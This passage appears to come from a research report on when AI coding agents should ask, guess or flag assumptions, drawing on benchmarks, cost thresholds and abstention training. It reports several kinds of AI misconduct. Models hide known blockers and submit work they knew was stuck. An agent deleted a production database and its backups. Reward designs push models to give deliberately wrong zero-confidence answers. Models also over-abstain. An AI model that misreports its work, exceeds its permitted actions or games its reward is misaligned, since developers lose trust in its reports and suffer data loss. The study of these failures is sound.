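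The idea of weighing an interruption against its expected benefit predates language models. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, applied it to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). One of his examples was LookOut, a program that read email messages and could help the user schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help and compared the expected utility of acting, asking and doing nothing. This comparison gives two probability thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the higher one. The thresholds are closer together when a needless question would annoy the user more.

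### How much asking improves the code

Vague requests are common. King and Flanigan cite a review of real bug reports that found 39% were too vague to show what a successful fix would look like.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured what agents lose when details are missing and how much they recover by asking. GPT-4o shortened 500 detailed bug reports from SWE-bench Verified into vague summaries. Agents then worked with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report. In the last setting, the instructions required agents to ask questions.

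Asking raised the share of bugs fixed by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. When allowed to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B fixed 54% as many. These models are old. The summaries also left out more error messages and code than real vague reports tend to, so the results probably overstate the usual value of asking.

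King and Flanigan also started from SWE-bench Verified, but gave the agent only an opening request and had it learn the rest in conversation. They tried three versions of an agent with each model. These are the results for GPT-5-mini:

| Version | Average exchanges with the user | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 2.1 | 34.3% |
| Agent designed to resolve ambiguity by asking | 4.5 | 54.2% |
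| Agent that also lists the details it still lacks | 8.4 | 58.8% |

The next version takes 2.4 more exchanges than the standard agent and solves 19.9 percentage points more tasks. By the formula, this is worthwhile if a failed task costs more than about 12 times as much as an exchange. The last version takes another 3.9 exchanges and solves another 4.6 percentage points of tasks, which is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about 85 times as much as an exchange. These figures are rough because the versions also differ in other ways, but they suggest that the first few questions are worth far more than later ones.

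A stronger model does not necessarily ask better questions. With the standard agent, GPT-5 averaged 12.2 exchanges per task and solved 47.5% of tasks. GPT-5-mini solved more in the second version, with an average of 4.5 exchanges. King and Flanigan attribute some of GPT-5's failures to unnecessary questions and others to a failure to follow up on missing details.

In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), one part of the system looks for gaps in the request and another writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on vague versions of SWE-bench Verified tasks, this design solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. If a failed task wastes 500 minutes, the 8.2-point gain justifies up to 41 minutes of extra questions per task. *CONTRA* compared its own method with this design on another benchmark, allowing five questions per task,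 and found that the earlier design often failed to ask necessary questions.

### Agents often fail to notice what is missing

An agent left to decide when to ask usually asks too little. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 that it could ask if anything was unclear, it asked nothing on 44% of the vague reports. Telling it that questions were critical to success reduced this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever its instructions. But Llama 3.1 70B, given the strongest instructions, asked questions even on 93% of the reports that were already complete.

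Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to spot. They hid three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many of the gaps become visible only after the agent has started exploring. The agent can send questions to a tool, which returns the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps and "irrelevant question" if it isn't.

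*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, Scale AI, summarizes the result: agents solve 80–90% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they have all the facts, but at most about 30% when they have to ask. On the programming half, which was harder, the best result, from Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

Part of this drop comes from the benchmark's design, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of finding each gap, it would find all four in a typical task only 41% of the time. The pass rates therefore make agents look worse at finding gaps than they are, but no model found more than 37% of the gaps on the programming tasks.

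HiL-Bench also found that only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on the programming tasks were about a real gap, so the model asked nearly four questions for each useful one. If a question takes five minutes, getting a useful answer takes about 19 minutes.

The researchers later tested commercial coding agents. With default settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code 3%. After they tuned the instructions and added their own tool for asking, Codex reached 53% and Claude Code 15%. One rule that helped Claude Code was to treat even answers implied by the existing code as not good enough. This rule suits a benchmark whose designers made sure the missing facts were nowhere in the code. In ordinary work, the rule would make an agent interrupt people with questions it could answer in seconds by searching.

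Ji and colleagues examined riskier work with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 tasks such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each task has 32 versions of the instructions, which vary in how clearly they state the action and the target, and in how far a mistake would spread. When an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went beyond what the task required in 55.8–67.8% of runs, depending on the model and software. Across all runs, including those in which the agent took no action, the rate was 27.0–46.3%.

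Agents did worst when the target was unclear. When the instructions named the exact target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the instructions gave only a vague reference that fitted several objects.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), so raising L in the threshold formula barely changed their behavior. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something specific to ask about, whereas a greater danger does not. The models were fairly small and the researchers had turned off the usual confirmation prompts, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a carefully supervised agent makes such mistakes.

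### What a question costs a real developer

The simulated users in these experiments reply immediately and never get annoyed. In HiL-Bench, they also know every missing fact. The results therefore show how much an answer can improve the code, but not how long asking takes.

A real developer has to read the question, find the answer and then get back to other work. If answering takes one minute and refocusing takes ten, A is 11 minutes. Three separate questions take 33 minutes, but three in one message take 13. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), the request was to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder used one message to ask whether this meant sorting and in which order, while Qwen2.5-Coder took three turns to get to the order.

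*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real use, with almost 18,000 sessions that developers agreed to share. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns, and they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts.

The data don't show how many of those corrections a question would have prevented, so they don't establish that Claude Code should ask far more often. Half of its turns lasted less than about 20 seconds. If a developer is watching and can see that the result is wrong, correcting it may take no longer than answering a question. But the developer may not notice a wrong unit in a database, because the result looks fine.

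Developers may also stop paying attention to questions. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, which Anthropic links to approval fatigue. The figure alone isn't proof that people approve by habit, because a developer who read every request carefully would approve the same share if 93% of the requested actions were harmless.

Habitual approval would make questions nearly useless, though. Suppose the assistant writes "I'll store cents, OK?" and the developer always types "yes". Then p′ equals p, and the question interrupts the developer without reducing the risk. "Does this column hold cents or dollars?" is a better question because the developer can't answer it with an automatic "yes".

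Some of the cost is waiting time, which an agent can reduce by working on something else. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. In the refund task, the agent could build the customer's confirmation page while waiting for an answer about units. This lowers A but doesn't eliminate it, because the developer still has to deal with the question.

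### When to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an answer helps at different points in a task. The researchers removed a detail from the instructions and supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions.

They reason that an answer can't rescue work the agent has already done on the wrong assumption. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact, then

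value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

On tasks that required various software tools, agents missing the goal needed to learn it early. Agents that never learned it succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 40% of tasks. They succeeded on 78% if they learned it 10% of the way through, 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through, and 39% if they learned it 70% of the way through. Missing input, such as which data source to use, remained somewhat useful for longer. But agents that learned it 90% of the way through succeeded less often than agents that never learned it (25% compared with 33%), perhaps because the late answer disrupted nearly finished work.

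On programming tasks where the missing detail was a constraint on the solution, agents succeeded 56% of the time if they never learned it and 68% of the time if they learned it 90% of the way through. These results contradict the claim in the paper's summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

When left to themselves, the models that asked for clarification did so late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every task in this test lacked some information.

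An agent that asks before exploring can miss much of what it needs to ask about. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore and 11% when it saw only the task description. Reading code doesn't commit the agent to an assumption, so the best time to ask is usually after it has read the relevant code and before it writes anything that depends on the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 worked in roughly this way in the Ambig-SWE experiments. It explored the code first and learned almost as much from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

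### When an answer does not help

The user may not know the answer to the assistant's question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked for implementation details that somebody reporting a bug couldn't provide. The Claude models asked how the software should behave and what exactly went wrong, which users are more likely to know.

The agent may also fail to use the answer. Even when Qwen 3 Coder was told which files to change, it sometimes searched for them again. It fixed 52% of the bugs where it had received this information and 55% of the others.

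If an assistant is limited by ability rather than missing information, even a perfect answer to its question leaves p′ well below 1. With all the missing facts supplied, the models in HiL-Bench still failed 15–33% of the programming tasks in all three attempts. Suppose an assistant is 80% likely to be right now and would be 85% likely with full information. If L/A is 10, the assistant is below the usual threshold of 0.9, so it would ask. But the answer would reduce the expected loss by only 0.05 × 10A = 0.5A, while asking adds A. The time would be better spent on more testing or a stronger model.

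An assistant therefore needs to estimate both how unclear the request is and how likely it is to succeed if the request is clear. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the model report these estimates separately and ask only when the first is high. The model judges clarity by whether a real user would accept any valid choice or probably has a preference they forgot to mention.

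### Guesses that come with a warning

Stating an assumption takes less time than asking a question because the work doesn't have to stop. Having this option also changes when the assistant should guess or ask. Suppose again that a note takes half a minute to read and prevents 60% of the loss from a wrong guess, while a question takes five minutes and prevents all of it. The assistant should add a note when 0.6(1 − p)L is more than half a minute. It should ask instead when the expected loss left after a note, 0.4(1 − p)L, is more than the extra 4.5 minutes for a question.

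| Task | Ask | Guess and state the assumption | Guess silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report heading (L = 25 minutes) | Below 0.55 | 0.55–0.97 | Above 0.97 |
| Refund column (L = 500 minutes) | Below 0.978 | 0.978–0.998 | Above 0.998 |

If it couldn't leave a note, the assistant would ask about the heading when its confidence was below 0.80 and about the refund column when its confidence was below 0.99. Notes therefore replace many questions about headings but few about refunds.

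A note helps only if somebody acts on it. If a note takes a tenth as much effort as a question, it must prevent more than a tenth of the loss to ever be the best choice. The note in Bun's code about replacing the stand-in size of 64 prevented nothing, because nobody followed it up. Developers are more likely to skip an important assumption in a long list of trivial ones, so an assistant should put "assumed cents, not confirmed" at the top of its report and leave out its choice of variable names.

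Assistants don't always disclose their doubts. Trinh and colleagues classified some of Claude Opus 4.6's failures in HiL-Bench as alignment failures. In 45% of these, the model had recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A warning would have taken almost no extra work, since the model had already found the problem.

This problem persists in more capable models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models could often report obstacles but didn't by default.

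Such omissions raise L even if the code contains no more errors than before, because the developer has no reason to check the guess.

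## Training and instructing a model to keep to a threshold

Assistants often guess when asking would be better, probably in part because of how developers grade and train the underlying models. A team that wants a model to abstain when its confidence is below 0.95 can say so in the prompt, or a developer can change the model's rewards in training. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on exam-style questions rather than code.

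### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule. "I don't know" always scores 0, but at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above 0. A model with a 1% chance of fixing a bug gains 0.01 points on average by submitting a patch.

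"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, an admission of doubt scores zero, the same as a patch that fails the tests.

Their 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
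| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, but GPT-5-mini would be ahead if graders deducted even a tenth of a point for each error. GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to have less knowledge. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may reject a method that prevents errors. Kalai and colleagues tried one in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when the scoring deducted one point for each error. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

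The gaps in a model's knowledge begin in pretraining, when it learns to predict text but cannot work out facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory in both papers predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The unit in one shop's refund column is even harder to get right, since it probably appears nowhere in the training text. Later training could teach the model to admit such gaps, but right-or-wrong grading does not reward it for doing so.

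Kalai and colleagues therefore want well-known tests such as SWE-bench to adopt their scoring rule and state a confidence target. Separate tests for made-up answers already exist, but they rarely appear on the main leaderboards. A target would affect the scores of even very accurate models. Claude Opus 5 has a 97% success rate on SWE-bench Verified. If it submitted a patch for every task, its average score would be 0.70 with a target of 0.9 and −2 with a target of 0.99.

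### Whether passing tests is a good enough grade

On SWE-bench, a patch counts as right if it passes the project's tests, and those tests can be wrong in both directions. Suppose they pass a share f of wrong patches and reject a share g of right ones. A patch that is right with probability p then passes with probability

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

A model that maximizes its score will compare this number, rather than p, with the target. For a target of 0.9, the effect is:

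| Wrong patches that pass | Right patches that fail | Submitting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0% | 5% | 0.947 |
| 0% | More than 10% | Never |

Tests that miss half of all wrong patches lower a target threshold of 0.9 to an effective 0.8, which is right when an error is 5 times as bad as asking a question, rather than 10 times. Tests that reject correct patches are a bigger problem at high targets. With a target of 0.99, if the tests catch every wrong patch but also reject more than 1% of correct ones, the best policy is never to submit.

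These calculations assume that the tests miss all kinds of error equally often. In practice, a test that wrongly expects 2500 in a column of dollars will pass every patch that makes the same mistake, so training would reward the model for being confident in that mistake. An agent's own tests are especially unsuitable for grading, since in *FeatureArc* only about half of the stages that passed them were correct.

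The scheme also leaves out some ambiguous requests. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake, so it falls outside their definition of an error. Grading patches by independent tests is therefore enough to teach a model to withhold patches that would visibly fail, but not to teach it to ask which unit a shop uses.

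### Telling a model the threshold

Telling a model the scoring rule has some effect even without special training. With a one-point penalty for each error on SimpleQA, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But all four models tested still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models compare their confidence with a stated threshold. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and calculated its confidence in each answer from its token probabilities, which they had recalibrated on another 1,000 questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to seek advice from an all-knowing model, and told GPT-4o to choose that option when its confidence was below a threshold. They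 varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. At any given threshold, it abstained more on questions where its earlier confidence had been low. The two factors affected abstention about equally, and question difficulty had almost no additional effect. This is good evidence that the model used its confidence to decide when to abstain.

GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold accurately, though. At 80% confidence, a model that followed the instruction exactly would answer until the threshold passed 80%, but GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. According to the researchers' fitted rule, even if it were completely confident, it would abstain more often than not once the threshold passed about 82%. The chance of abstaining also rose gradually, from 50% to about 73% when the threshold increased by 31 points.

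This caution contrasts with the overconfidence of the four newer models on SimpleQA. The setup may explain part of the difference, because GPT-4o could get perfect advice by abstaining and the newer models could not. So a team can't assume a model will err in the same direction in every setting.

Telling a model to be cautious can prevent errors but also lose right answers. In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave no threshold and told GPT-4o that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It abstained on 57% of the questions, and gave 229 fewer wrong answers and 337 fewer right ones than when it had to answer everything. That is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 2.5 times as bad as an abstention.

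The wording of the instruction greatly affected how often the model abstained. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Of 20 paraphrases tested, one made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. A team that writes a threshold into its instructions should therefore test the exact wording on the model it uses.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly, by adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence. This varied its abstention rate from 7% to 66.5%, which is strong evidence that confidence affects whether the model abstains. But all the models were older and had to reply without reasoning first, so the size of their biases is a poor guide to how biased current assistants are.

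### How readily current models guess

Current models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at among those it did not answer correctly. The firm published the first figure below in November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the others in October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

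| Model | Guessed, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These figures are not overall error rates. At a rate of 50%, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly gets 10% wrong, and one that answers 40% correctly gets 30% wrong. A low rate doesn't prove that a model has a good threshold, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

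AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, not code, so it can't show how often these models would guess a refund unit they could look up. But their results still vary enough that a team should, when it switches models, recheck how often its assistant asks.

### Training with a fixed penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks are given rewards, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored highest. To teach abstention, a developer can give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. As with penalties in tests, answering then scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 0.9.

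*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of this kind. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Each model learns only one threshold, so a shop that wanted 0.80 for report headings and 0.99 for refund columns would need one model trained with a penalty of 4 and another with a penalty of 99. If developers became harder to reach with questions, the thresholds would change and both models would need retraining.

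### Training a model to report its confidence

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the developer to choose a threshold before training. The model gives a confidence c with each answer, and a separate rule later compares c with whatever threshold applies. During training, the reward is the average of what the model would have earned at every possible threshold.

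For a single threshold t, a right answer scores 1, an error scores −1 and abstaining scores 2t − 1. If the model is right with probability q, answering scores 2q − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when q > t.

The model answers at every threshold up to c and abstains at every threshold above it. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the thresholds at which it answers contribute c to the average if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. The thresholds at which it abstains contribute

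∫(2t − 1)dt from c to 1 = c − c².

The total is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit one formula:

reward = 2cy − c² = y − (c − y)².

The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. If the model reports confidence c and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2cq − c². This is highest when c = q, where it equals q², so the model gains both by reporting its true chance of being right and by improving that chance.

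The incentive to report confidence accurately is weak at high thresholds, because reporting c when the true chance of being correct is q lowers the expected reward by only (c − q)². A model that reports 0.99 when its true chance is 0.95 loses 0.0016 points, but for a refund column that gap in confidence could determine whether it guesses or asks. Wu and colleagues also derive a reward that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 and penalizes confident errors more heavily.

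They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard math problems, letting it abstain raised the logarithm of its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. These figures measure how much each model improved by abstaining, not whether the small model made fewer errors than GPT-5.

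### Setting the target in the prompt

Wu and colleagues had first tried a more direct method. They put a random threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for errors to match it. The model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was, and it abstained too much even when the threshold was zero.

He and colleagues trace this failure to a step in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO generates several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong:

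| Target | Rewards (right, wrong) | After subtracting the average | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, −1 | 0.5, −1.5 | 0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 1, −9 | 2.5, −7.5 | 0.58, −1.73 |

The division removes the difference between the two targets, so the model can't learn from the size of the penalty. The difference remains only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

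Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division, but then large penalties can dominate training. An error at a target of 0.99, for example, loses 99 points. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer earns 1 − t and an error earns −t, which leaves the threshold unchanged. When the researchers kept b at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and when they kept it at 1, the model did not learn to distinguish the targets.

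Two models were trained on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematical and half requiring the model to combine facts from several sources. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about 9 points short of the highest target.

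The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, met its targets on competition mathematics. On obscure facts, its accuracy missed the target by an average of 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 21 points on AA-Omniscience. When it had to answer every question on SimpleQA-Verified, it got only 8% right, so it should have declined nearly all of them. Pooling all the questions gives an average shortfall of just 0.1 points, because the sets of easier questions are much larger.

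### Giving up on hard tasks

Penalties might teach a model to abstain on tasks it could have learned to solve. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug in 30% of its attempts. If a correct fix scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, each attempt scores −6 on average, while abstaining scores 0. The model may soon stop trying and never get the practice that could have raised its success rate to 95%.

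Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found a related problem with rewards for stated confidence. They doubled the confidence penalty in Wu and colleagues' formula, making the reward y − 2(c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a chance q of being right and reports it honestly earns 2q² − q on average, which is negative when q is below one half. In that case, it can earn more, about 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence near zero.

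The table shows the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters on questions from which the researchers had removed some of the sources.

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Single confidence penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double confidence penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The double penalty cut accuracy by more than half on the hard questions but by only about a sixth on the easy ones. Some of the model's replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of math problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. The single penalty, Wu and colleagues' reward, did almost no harm.

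RLEC seems to avoid this problem too. When the larger model had to answer every question, it got 64.1% right, compared with 64.0% after ordinary training. One likely reason is that a tenth of the training prompts had a target of zero, so the model kept practicing questions it would otherwise have declined. The objection justifies checking a model's accuracy with abstention turned off, but not giving up on training models to abstain.

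When a task is hard, a coding agent can also search the code, run more tests or ask the user a question. If a question counts as an abstention and every abstention earns 0, a precise question, such as which unit a refund amount is in, earns no more than giving up. It would be better to let the agent continue after the user answers, then reward it for the value of the finished code minus a penalty for asking.

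### From exam questions to long coding tasks

None of these three training experiments included code, but there is some evidence that what a model learns about its confidence carries over to other subjects. After training only on mathematics, Wu and colleagues' model had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. On average, RLEC's larger model fell only 0.2 points short of its targets on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, but 7 points short on GPQA, which has harder science questions.

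RLEC did worst on obscure facts, and the refund unit is more like an obscure fact than a math problem, because reasoning can't reveal it. The agent may be able to look it up, but first has to notice that it doesn't know the unit.

Long tasks also make the training harder. An exam question needs one decision about whether to answer, but an agent may discover a missing fact after an hour of work and have to decide whether to stop. GRPO needs several attempts at each task, which takes little compute for a short question and far more for a large code change. If the reward arrives only at the end, it does little to show at which step the agent should have asked a question. Until somebody tests these methods on long coding tasks, a team should measure how well a trained assistant keeps to a threshold on the team's own tasks.

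### Fitting the threshold to different costs

One trained threshold can't suit every kind of change, but putting the target in the prompt partly solves this. A single model could then receive a target of 0.80 for a report heading and a higher one for a refund column. But RLEC's training targets went no higher than 0.90, and the researchers tested none above 0.95. A refund column can need 0.99.

Training a model to report its confidence doesn't automatically solve this either. He et al. compared RLEC with RLCR, which does this, and found that the RLCR model reported only values with one decimal place, such as 0.8 or 0.9. Those values are too coarse to separate guesses that are 95% likely to be right from guesses that are 99% likely.

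Somebody also has to choose the confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state one in their requests. The developer who asks for the refund code is unlikely to, so the assistant would have to get it from settings the team has prepared.

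## Policies for different kinds of code change

No team has time to estimate L for every edit, but it can sort changes into a few kinds and write a rule for each. The numbers in this table are illustrative and assume that asking takes 5 minutes. Where there are two values of L, the lower assumes that late repairs take barely longer than early ones, and the higher assumes that they take up to 100 times as long, as in the refund calculation.

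| Kind of change | L (minutes) | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | 10 | 0.50 | Guess unless a wrong guess is more likely than a right one |
| Tested internal function | 10.8 or 69.5 | 0.54 or 0.93 | Search, then usually guess and state the assumption |
| Shared data format, with damage in production | 110.8 or 169.5 | 0.95 or 0.97 | Search, and ask if that doesn't settle it |
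| Irreversible deletion | 10,000 | 0.9995 | Don't guess: take a reversible route or ask |

The 10,000 minutes are about four weeks of one person's work, which is how long it might take to rebuild a customer database from emails and bank statements.

The dispute over how long late repairs take matters most for the internal function. An assistant that is 80% sure should guess if late repairs are quick and ask if they are slow. With the same confidence, it should ask about the data format under either assumption. Even for the function, the wrong choice wastes little time: about 3 minutes for asking needlessly, and about 9 on average for guessing when it should have asked. A team that finds both assumptions equally plausible can average the two values of L, which gives about 40 minutes and a threshold of 0.88. Measured repair times for small software were much closer to the lower value, so many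 teams could use a lower threshold.

The rule should depend on what a change does, not on the kind of file it is in. A throwaway script that deletes live customer records belongs in the last row. Scripts can also stay in use longer than planned. If there is a 5% chance that the shop keeps a script, and a mistake in it would then waste 200 minutes, L rises from 10 to 19.5 minutes and the threshold from 0.50 to 0.74.

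### Irreversible changes

A threshold of 0.9995 allows one wrong deletion in 2,000. By the earlier sample-size calculation, a team would need about 5,990 correct deletions in a row to show that an assistant meets it. Hardly any team will have such a record, so a fixed rule has to replace the threshold. The assistant should either make the deletion reversible or ask first, however sure it is.

The rule should cover only deletions that lose something valuable. Deleting a folder of build files is permanent, but one command creates them again.

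Making a reversible change is often better than asking a question. Suppose the assistant renames a database table instead of deleting it, and the shop deletes the table a month later if nobody has missed it. Renaming takes an extra minute, and a wrong guess takes 20 minutes to fix. If the guess is right with probability p, the expected time is 1 + 20(1 − p) minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes for a question whenever p is above 0.80. Asking also carries risk, because even if a developer wrongly approves only one deletion in 1,000, the expected loss is 10 minutes per deletion.

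OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes publicly how the company wants its models to behave, recommended backups and trial runs before irreversible steps, and a record of how to reverse changes. It also preferred actions the assistant could undo itself to ones the user would have to undo. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead.

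A backup helps only if it can be restored. If restoring the table failed 1% of the time and the data were then lost, L would be about 120 minutes instead of 20, and the assistant would need to be 97% sure. The assistant also shouldn't be able to delete the backup. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a task in a trial environment, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose system car-rental businesses relied on.

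When a change can't be made reversibly, the assistant has to ask, but a simple request for approval may not stop many dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, stopped 89%.

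Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a deletion is right, so the expected loss is 100 minutes. If the rates in this test applied, human approval would reduce the loss to 86 minutes and the classifier to 11. The total loss from renaming the table would be 1.2 minutes. The classifier may do worse on a wrong deletion that looks like part of the job, since its success in the test depended on which commands the testers chose.

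A more useful question gives the developer facts to check. Ji and colleagues cite an access-control model by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the decision to allow a request depends partly on the action, the object and the environment. An assistant could state all three, along with its evidence, by writing, "I plan to delete the table refunds_old in production. I found no program that reads it, but I can't see the accounting team's code. Do they use it?"

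### Signs of a high downstream cost

An assistant can find several signs of a high L in the code and its surroundings.

| Sign | Where to look | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Many dependents | Code that calls the function or reads the value | A search misses programs in other repositories |
| A public interface | Published packages and documented web services | Outsiders may rely on undocumented behavior too |
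| Stored data | Database writes and file formats | A temporary copy can look like a permanent record |
| Security code | Logins, permissions and encryption | A security flaw can sit in ordinary file-handling code |
| Poor test coverage | The share of code that the tests run | A test can run the code and expect the wrong result |
| Difficult rollback | Release scripts, backups and update methods | Restoring old code doesn't restore changed data |

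Dependents mainly add rework, as in the model where R = nw. External dependents on a public interface are worse than the same number of internal ones, because the team can't correct its customers' programs and may not know who those customers are. When a change affects stored data, an error does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, since every new refund adds another wrong entry. Good tests and easy rollback lower L by catching an error sooner or limiting the damage.

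The assistant can misjudge L and p for the same reason. Suppose a payout program in another repository reads the refund column as dollars. If the assistant doesn't find that program, it misses both the evidence against guessing cents and the main reason a wrong guess would do serious harm. It will then be too confident and use too low a threshold. The assistant should therefore lower L after finding no dependents only if it could see the places where they are likely to be.

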